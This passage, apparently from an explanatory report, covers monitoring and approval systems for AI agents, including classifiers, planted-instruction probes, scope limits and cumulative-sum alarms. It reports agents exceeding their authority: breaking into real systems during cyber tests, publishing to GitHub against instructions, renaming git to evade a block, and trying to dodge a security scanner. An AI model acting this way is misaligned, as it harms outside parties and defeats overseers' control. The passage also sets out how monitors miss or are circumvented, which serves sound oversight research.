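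This is fairly easy to fix. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data, it flagged only 7.6% of the remaining Swahili conversations and caught just as many real failures. Somebody first has to check that the 20 examples are harmless. The choice of measure also matters. A detector based on *perplexity*, or how badly a language model predicts the text, flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations without any extra examples. Combined with the classifier, it still caught 43% of the failures.

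An overseer could also check flagged inputs a second time, as Anthropic's two-stage classifier does with actions. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) applies this approach to robots. When a statistical detector flags a camera image, a second model, which can interpret images, classifies it as a real failure or a harmless oddity.

Dangerous events may also look normal. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on records of AI agents solving escape-room puzzles together. The anomalies were the agents' own mistakes rather than bad inputs, but the statistical problem is similar. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the best detector without training examples scored 0.60, and the best trained only on normal steps scored 0.70. With labelled examples of mistakes, the best score rose to 0.88.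 Detectors without labelled mistakes were often worse at spotting errors that ruined a puzzle than errors that did no damage.

One reason is that a vector captures only the differences a model has learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The model gave dogs and cats similar vectors because its training had never required it to tell them apart. As a result, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.54 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than guessing. In tests on larger image models, keeping only the most relevant dimensions improved the score by more than 10 points on average. However, the relevant dimensions were different for each kind of unfamiliar image, so an overseer would need to know in advance which kind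 to expect.

### Instructions from someone other than the user

*Trust The Typical* (2026) is more hopeful about anomaly detection, arguing that adversarial prompts, including planted instructions, are unusual by definition because they have to deviate from natural language. That may be true of garbled text, but a planted instruction can also be a polite sentence in good English. "Please send a copy to the address below" is routine in an email from the user's manager and dangerous in one from a stranger. The danger depends on who wrote the instruction and whether the user would want the agent to obey it, and an overseer can't determine either by measuring how much an input differs from past ones.

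A useful trigger for suspicion is an instruction that both comes from someone other than the user and asks for something the user's task doesn't require. Treating every instruction in a file as an attack would flag some that the user wants the agent to follow. For example, many software projects include a file that tells developers to run the tests before they submit a change.

Claude Code screens for planted instructions with a *probe*, a detector that scans tool results, such as file contents, web pages and command output, before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request, and the agent keeps working. This makes sense under the cost rule because a needless warning does far less harm than a needless stop, so an overseer can tolerate many more needless warnings.

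Anthropic pairs the probe with the classifier that judges actions. It withholds tool results from the classifier, so an instruction planted in them can't influence it directly. An attacker would have to get the instruction past the probe, persuade the agent to act on it, and make the resulting action look both safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic's account of the design gives error rates for the action classifier but not for the probe.

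Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test software versions from July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with planted instructions, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The comparison system was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| System | Checks in use | Successful attacks |
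|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, including the probe | None in 720 attempts |
| Latest Claude models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access, without review | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even with the checks off, so the test can't show how much the probe contributes. It is better evidence that the models themselves are hard to hijack. Anthropic's published figures also don't include how often the probe flags harmless content.

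Even the finding of zero successes in 720 attempts is less certain than it appears, because the ten attempts at each scenario may tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, the evidence is closer to 72 trials, and zero successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI has since updated its automatic review.

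A bigger limitation is that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. When Gray Swan, an AI security company, retried 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models, those that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who optimised against the current Claude models would probably do better. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* has already reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked with Sonnet 5 and other models.

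### Signs that an assumption is false

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment covers four incidents. In each, an agent had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target's computer. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

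Anthropic first said that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, Anthropic revised this and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models had said. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

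One of its experiments compared how Mythos 5 read the same inputs during a run and outside it. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised such evidence at only 1% of its actions. At 72% it described the result as part of the simulation, and at the other 27% it didn't address whether the system was real. The inputs were therefore informative and the model could interpret them, but it rarely did so during the task.

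An anomaly detector might well have missed these inputs, because agents routinely come across registration pages and security certificates. They were alarming only because the prompt had said the agent had no internet access, in which case it couldn't have received a reply from a public website. An overseer could have used this as a trigger to halt the agent at its first contact with any system outside the test. In one case, the agent's target going offline was an even earlier sign.

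| Model | Input that contradicted an assumption | Later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reply from the real internet (action 30) | Published the package (about action 1,400) |
| Internal research model | Its target had gone offline (action 486) | Began breaking into outside systems (action 772) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's website (action 1,816) | Began downloading users' email addresses (action 1,841) |

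If stopped at the warning sign, Mythos 5 would still have been more than 1,300 actions away from publishing anything. Opus 4.7 took only 25 actions between the warning sign and the download, and was already attacking the site during that time, so a trigger that depended on someone reading a log would have come too late.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times and ended up breaking into an outsider's machine. An overseer should halt an agent that is trying to stop, and this doesn't require a detector.

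The decision to halt shouldn't depend on how the agent interprets the evidence. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model acknowledged that its target might be real, but it took actions outside the test about as often as before. Only telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

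Reminders also wore off quickly. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The warnings from Claude Code's probe may fade similarly, although Anthropic tested reminders about scope, not warnings about planted text.

The agent's interpretation can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. An overseer checking whether an assumption still holds should look at the tool results themselves.

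Anthropic has since built a trigger of this kind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors agents for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. In the September assessment, Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after learning about the first three incidents.

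Network records are better evidence for halting an agent than web addresses in its transcript. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, the first pass flagged 9.2 million of them. A closer review by Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An overseer who halted every run that mentioned a web address would interrupt much harmless work. Anthropic advises its testing partners to seal cyber tests by default, with a connection only to the model itself. In such a test, any other connection is a reason to halt.

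Anthropic also advises partners to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". A configuration error can make the statement about access false, and the agent may then explain away whatever contradicts it. The instruction not to access the internet still applies if the agent does have access.

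## Which single actions should wait for approval?

An overseer can also judge each proposed action directly, regardless of what the agent has read. *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) proposes scoring each action's *criticality* from 0 (minimal potential harm) to 1 (extreme potential harm). In the paper's hypothetical example, a household robot breaks a request such as "prepare dinner" into steps, a separate model scores each step, and the robot asks permission only for steps that score above a threshold.

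The score measures potential harm because actual harm can be much harder to work out. Sending a secret military report to "B.M." is probably fine if B.M. is a colleague but disastrous if B.M. is an enemy spy. A simple model can still flag this step for approval without identifying B.M. The same model might also give a high score to putting detergent in the laundry, because detergent would be dangerous in a salad. The robot would then ask some unnecessary questions, which Spielberg and Azaria accepted in exchange for a simpler model.

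One paper suggests setting the score threshold for approval by asking several people which actions in a sample should need permission. The threshold would be the highest score that still caught 95% of the actions most people said should need it. The paper doesn't report building or testing a model. The score also doesn't depend on what the user asked for, so "delete the branch" gets the same score whether or not the user named that branch.

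### What makes an action worth stopping

Permission systems for current agents use additional criteria. The examples below come from the default block list in *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's approval settings.

| Property of the action | Why it matters | Example that Claude Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Nobody can repair the damage cheaply | Permanently destroying files that existed before the session |
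| Affects many people or systems | One mistake causes many losses | A command on a shared cluster that also catches other users' jobs |
| Goes beyond what the user authorised | The user is more likely to object | Deleting a database that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name |
| Reaches outside the trusted environment | The company can't call data back | Sending sensitive data to an outside address |
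| Weakens a safeguard | Later mistakes are harder to catch | Removing a test that checks access controls |

Under the cost rule, a lack of authorisation mainly raises *p*, the probability that the action is harmful. The other properties mainly raise *L*, the loss if it is harmful. Many of the worst actions have a high *p* and a high *L*. Claude Code's classifier stopped two such cases. In one, a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

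In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions short and had a model continue each one in the user's place, steering the agent into situations that might lead it to overreach. Another model then gave separate scores, from 1 to 10, for how far the agent had gone beyond the user's request and how serious the consequences were. About seven in ten cases scored 1, and the averages for the three agents were between 1.38 and 1.53.

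An overseer needs to catch the exceptions. When their own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, agents used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 cases out of 100. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. If a user asks "Why is this slow?", an agent that starts rewriting the code has exceeded its authority, even if the new code is faster.

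### How Claude Code decides

Claude Code's automatic approval system puts each action through three steps, and most actions never reach the third:

1. *Fixed rules.* Tools that only read or search can run without review. So can commands that the user has specifically approved in advance, such as one that runs the project's tests. Claude Code suspends broader approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because an agent could write almost any harmful action as a Python program.
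2. *Edits inside the project.* The agent can change most project files freely, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can restore them. Some protected files are exceptions.
3. *The classifier.* A separate model reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Its first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage receives the same material and reasons carefully before it answers. The March 2026 results from Anthropic include the error rates in the earlier example and a further test on attempted data leaks:

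| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first stage has flagged, so it stops fewer harmless calls but lets more overeager ones through. On these figures, it releases about 95% of the harmless calls it receives and 11% of the overeager ones.

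For the company with 10,000 calls a day, that means about 810 fewer false alarms and one more harmful call missed. If each false alarm interrupts a person, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a harmful call does less than about 780 times as much damage as an interruption, so it is worthwhile at the earlier figure of 500 times. For an action that could wipe a production database and do 5,000 times as much damage as an interruption, the company would do better to treat a flag from the first stage as final.

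Letting either of two reviewers block an action can stop many legitimate actions while preventing few wrong ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from access-control software. Adding a second model that could veto the first one's approvals removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 of the 767 lawful requests.

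The 17% is uncertain because the sample is small and because it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The classifier might miss a larger share of the unnoticed actions.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Partly as a result, its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager actions.

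### When does a request count as consent?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed code changes). The agent then *force-pushes*, which overwrites the history of the branch on the shared server, although the user never agreed to that. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

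The earlier example of "clean up old branches", from Anthropic's incident log, shows how the mistake can arise. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The command is clearly dangerous, because colleagues may still need those branches and may not be able to recover them. The user probably wanted something deleted, and a classifier that checked no further would let the command run. But the request doesn't specify whether "old branches" includes those on the server or those belonging to other people, or how old a branch must be to count. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so under Anthropic's rules the classifier should block the command.

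Claude Code now requires an approval to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, a user who approves a force-push must also name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it also covers later ones. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, but Claude Code can lose the instruction when it shortens a long conversation to save space, so a user who needs a guarantee should add a fixed rule.

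Ambiguous requests cause many more errors than Anthropic's figures suggest. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete branches or stored files. Claude Code let through 81.0% of the agent's unauthorised actions. Some never reached the classifier. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files, and Claude Code allows such edits without review. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

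These rates aren't comparable with the 17%. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as similar jobs belonging to different users, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work.

Much of the problem is that the requests didn't say what was out of scope. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, on Codex and on Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex 93% and Qwen Code 80%. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any tool result contained the rule that made the action out of scope. Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request saying which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could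 touch, and had the products judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from its earlier 54% because it judged only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its decisions varied when Yang and colleagues repeated the test. The improvement is still large. Stating the limits also helped the agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing a statement of scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

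Using a stronger model as the checker helped much less. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

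Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements left nothing out. But real users rarely list what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes. When a missing limit matters, an overseer can stop the agent and ask the user for it. "Whose branches should the agent delete?" is a better question than "Allow this command?", because the answer also settles whether to allow later deletions.

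Even when the limits are clear, a checker may decide that breaking them does little harm. In one run with the limits stated, Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. It usually noted that the action was small or reversible. The cost rule can support such a decision, since a low *L* justifies letting more doubtful calls through. But a checker often doesn't know what a file is worth to its owner, so its estimate of *L* is least reliable when the agent handles someone else's property. An overseer therefore has good reason to treat ownership as a fixed limit, regardless of the estimated risk.

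### When the command doesn't show its effects

A command may also leave out what the overseer needs to know. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. Yang and colleagues found that, with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when given only the commands, but 4% when also given earlier tool results, which showed who owned each job. Claude Code's classifier isn't given tool results, which protects it from instructions planted in them but also deprives it of this kind of information.

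Other commands run code that the checker hasn't read. The standard example in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only the build files, but in another, where the clean-up instructions are different, exactly the same command deletes the source code and its history.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace and records which files it changes, which passwords it reads and which connections it attempts. An AI model then compares these effects with the user's request and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 harmless versions that used the same command. With Claude Code's own classifier, 62.7%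 of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper in its place, 6.9% did, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions.

In a separate test, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had no record of effects, so stricter judgement alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The extra step added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed. But a sealed test can't undo an email or a payment, and it may not reveal code that does harm only later, so such actions still need approval before they run.

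### What should happen after a block?

When Claude Code blocks an action, it now usually gives the agent the name of the rule as the reason, and tells it to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. Halting the agent at every flag would be much more disruptive. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would stop 55% of sessions with 200 harmless calls (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. If the agent can try again, the same errors cause less than one retry per session on average. OpenAI reports that Codex, which has a similar reviewer, finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

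The risk is that the agent will keep trying until a version of the action gets through. Suppose a harmful action has a 17% chance of passing each time the agent proposes a new version. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. These figures are too high because real attempts aren't independent, and a classifier that blocks a deletion will probably block a reworded one. But some agents look for ways around a block. Lim and Neo cite a case in which Claude Mythos 5 evaded a block on git, the version-control program, by giving it another name.

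Claude Code limits this risk by handing control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms often share a cause, so three in a row are less rare than they would be if each were independent. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The user may not judge better than the classifier, since paid testers in an Anthropic study approved most of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked.

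The limit of twenty is practical only because the second stage removes most false alarms. An agent doing harmless work would reach the limit after about 235 calls on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

An agent running unattended has nobody to ask for approval. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached a limit on refused actions. According to its current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer prevents further attempts. Codex still stops after repeated refusals. If an agent has access to anything valuable, stopping seems safer, because it loses at most a night's work.

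A user who thinks a block was wrong needs some way to overrule it without permitting every similar action. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a refused action. OpenAI says the reviewer checks the action again on the retry, and the approval doesn't extend to similar actions.

### Do reviewers agree on what is risky?

All these error rates depend on somebody's decision about which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan collected 125 actions, mostly hard cases such as installing a new software package or deploying to a test server. Three simulated reviewers, an AI model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance-minded person, then labelled them. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. The formula is

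κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of reviewers and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means that pairs of reviewers agree about 71% of the time.

The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they disagreed about at least 42. Blocking one of those actions would be a false alarm to one reviewer and a correct catch to the other. A difference of a few percentage points between two classifiers may therefore come from the labels. The majority view of the simulated reviewers also matched Turan's own labels only 74% of the time.

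The simulated reviewers were meant to have different attitudes to risk, so some of this disagreement was built in. People reviewing ordinary work might agree more. Jing and colleagues gave three security specialists 200 cases, such as a refund by someone whose authority was either still active or already withdrawn. The policy and the evidence of permission were written out for each case, and all three specialists agreed on 186 of them, with a kappa of 0.91. Unlike most of Turan's cases, these were designed to have a right answer, so we can't tell from the gap exactly how much written rules help. But the gap is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that most out-of-scope actions broke rules nobody had stated.

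People will still disagree about some actions even when the facts are clear, because they differ in how much risk they will accept. The company has to decide whether an agent may install a new package without asking before it can measure how often its classifier is wrong.

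## When does a run of harmless-looking steps call for a stop?

A company can decide which actions need approval and still be harmed by actions that don't. Suppose an agent may issue refunds below $100 without asking. Forty refunds of $95 to the same account total $3,800, but each is within the limit, so a checker that judges each refund separately will approve them all.

Such a checker may also see only a small part of the work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex within OpenAI. The automatic reviewer examined the 720 actions that reached outside the agent's sandbox (its sealed workspace) and refused 7 of them. In 3 of those cases the agent stopped to ask the user. This caused very little interruption, but the reviewer didn't judge the other 9,280 actions, and a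 plan can go wrong long before any action reaches outside the sandbox.

Reading the whole sequence helps only if the monitor can recognise what is wrong with it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a medical agent that finds reports of headaches and muscle twitching on a dashboard. The agent changes the level, pulse duration and frequency of the patient's stimulation on its own, then tells the patient about the change. Two content filters labelled the record safe. One of them, Qwen3Guard-4B, gave a score of 0.00 throughout, even though it reread the growing record after each step.

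The paper's own detector, TACIT, reads a language model's internal states. Finding the harm was easier for TACIT than avoiding stopping an agent that was about to do the right thing. For example, an agent that opens a file of exposed passwords may be about to warn the user about it.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case inside the company involving a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

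In one internal test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Contributors to the public project it was working on were supposed to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the project's instructions instead of OpenAI's. It spent an hour finding a way past the restriction on outside access, then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

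In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful, private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then tried a method that the scanner wouldn't catch and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI presents this as a case where each step can look acceptable but the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The example is imperfect because the block was a warning. Still, a checker with no record of the first attempt would have missed that warning when judging the second. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row provides a simple record of this kind, although a single block would not have reached the limit.

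Because of incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of long sessions. Finally, it added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

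OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent started another session with looser permissions than the job needed. In another, it explored its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into some colleagues' machines. In a third, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on one machine. The low rating may be partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it did anything.

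The replay is weak evidence about how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had already learned from the replayed failures when it built them. OpenAI doesn't report how many catches, misses or false alarms there were. It also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour when replayed, so a run without harm doesn't necessarily mean the monitor worked.

After the test, OpenAI restored limited internal access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The first safeguards were deliberately conservative and interrupted users more than necessary, so OpenAI has kept adjusting them to reduce the interruptions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the pause but objected that the monitor mostly catches bad attempts and doesn't remove the model's tendency to make them. The training on remembering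 instructions partly addresses this objection, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the model now attempts something forbidden.

### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor that rereads the whole trajectory after every step of a 1,000-step task reads about 500,000 steps in total. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive arrangement for training and testing, in which simple detectors check every token and send possible problems to more powerful models, which examine the full sequence. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

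An overseer can also score each step once and keep a running total. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule of this kind in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The usual name for it is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Each step receives a score, its *log-likelihood ratio*:

ℓₜ = log [*P*(step | something is wrong) / *P*(step | all is normal)].

The score is positive if the step is more typical of an agent in trouble, and negative if it is more typical of normal work. The total after step *t* is

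*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

and the overseer stops the agent when *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose a suspicious step scores +0.5, a normal step scores −0.1 and the threshold is 3. One suspicious step brings the total to 0.5, well below the threshold. Six in a row bring it to 3, and the agent stops. If the agent takes five suspicious steps and then five normal ones, the total rises to 2.5 and falls to 2.0, so two more suspicious steps would stop it.

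The total never falls below zero, so an agent can't build up credit. Without that floor, 1,000 normal steps would take the total to −100, and the agent could then take 205 suspicious steps in a row without reaching the threshold. The floor matters because a hijacked agent may have worked normally for hours before it read the planted instruction.

With natural logarithms, these scores fit a kind of step that makes up 13% of an agent's steps in normal work and 21% when it is in trouble. Six such steps in a row are about 20 times as likely when something is wrong as when nothing is (*e*³ ≈ 20). If one session in 1,000 goes wrong, they raise the chance of trouble from 0.1% to about 2%. Reading a session might take an engineer 50 minutes, or 10 units of cost, and a bad session might lose 500 units. Under the cost rule, a stop is then justified when the chance of trouble reaches 10/500, also 2%,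 so a threshold of 3 is about right for that run of steps.

A higher threshold means fewer false stops but a longer delay. The table gives approximate averages for the same 13% and 21%, assuming each step is independent of the others.

| Threshold | Steps between false stops in normal work | Steps before a stop once something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 860 | 84 |
| 5 | 7,400 | 160 |

If one total covered all of the company's 10,000 daily calls, the lower threshold would produce about 12 false stops a day and the higher threshold one or two. The delays are long because the two kinds of agent differ so little at each step. An agent can do a lot of damage in 84 steps, so the overseer still needs a separate check for any single action that could be disastrous.

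*SafeDream* (2026) applies the rule to conversations in which a user gradually leads a model towards a harmful answer. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total. When the total is fairly high but below the threshold, the system looks for more evidence before it raises an alarm. An overseer of agents could ask a question in this middle range instead of stopping the work.

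*SafeDream* cites a 1986 proof that CUSUM gives the shortest delay for a given false alarm rate. The standard proof assumes independent observations and exact likelihood ratios, but a language model's risk score at best approximates a likelihood ratio. The observations are probably not independent either. An agent repairing a broken login system may take six suspicious steps for one harmless reason, and a simple sum counts that reason six times. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing each observation with what one would expect given everything before it.

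Noise can also make the total grow. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tracks how each new input changes an agent's internal state, and removes noise before adding up the changes because a plain running sum would accumulate it too. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) uses a cumulative sum to find prompt injections spread thinly over many events. It subtracts the median score of harmless events but doesn't offer a calibrated false alarm rate, so an overseer would have to measure that rate on their own agents' work. Adding up scores also can't help if they contain no information, as when Qwen3Guard-4B gave every step 0.00.

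### Does one error predict the next?

Errors at different steps might also not be independent because one can lead to another, which is more worrying. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may mislead it again.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. They distinguish action errors, such as an invalid command, from state errors, which are false beliefs or claims about the project. The rate of errors of type *i* at time *t* is

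λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*) d*N*ⱼ(*s*).

Here μᵢ is the baseline rate, *N*ⱼ counts past errors of type *j*, and φᵢⱼ is how much an error of type *j* at time *s* still raises the rate of type *i* at time *t*. In the full model, μ and φ can fall when a person checks more carefully.

Suppose there is one type of error, with a baseline rate of 0.02 errors a minute. Each error adds 0.10 to the rate, and this addition fades as *e*^(−*t*/2), with *t* in minutes. One minute after an error, the rate is 0.02 + 0.061 = 0.081, about four times the baseline. After ten minutes, it is almost back to the baseline. Each error directly causes 0.2 more errors on average.

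Yan and colleagues tested whether this kind of history improves predictions in two sets of records. The first, AgentLogs, contains coding agents' work on GitHub, from which they kept 163 sessions in five projects. In one session, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong address, and three minutes later it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. The second, ODCV-Bench, is a benchmark of tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Its 950 runs included 9,017 scorable decisions, of which 270 were failures.

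For each set, the researchers compared a model that used information about earlier errors with one that didn't. Both used context such as the project and how far the work had progressed. The gains below are in *nats*, units of natural-log likelihood, on data not used for fitting.

| Records | What the model predicted | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | When errors occur | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
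| AgentLogs | When errors occur and their type | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether a decision fails | 4.2 per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The gains are modest. The AgentLogs test contained 52 errors, so the 10.0 nats come to about 0.19 per error, equivalent to each error being about 1.2 times as likely under the model with history. Only 8 of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, so there were few cases where one error could have led to another.

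Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and the AgentLogs labels provisional. They had already tried various models and run a smaller test on 26 sessions. In that test, the gains were 1.9 nats for timing and 5.8 for timing and type together, and both 95% intervals included zero. In the larger test, history made the predictions slightly worse for one of the five projects. The published intervals don't account for uncertainty from the labels or from the earlier search for a good model.

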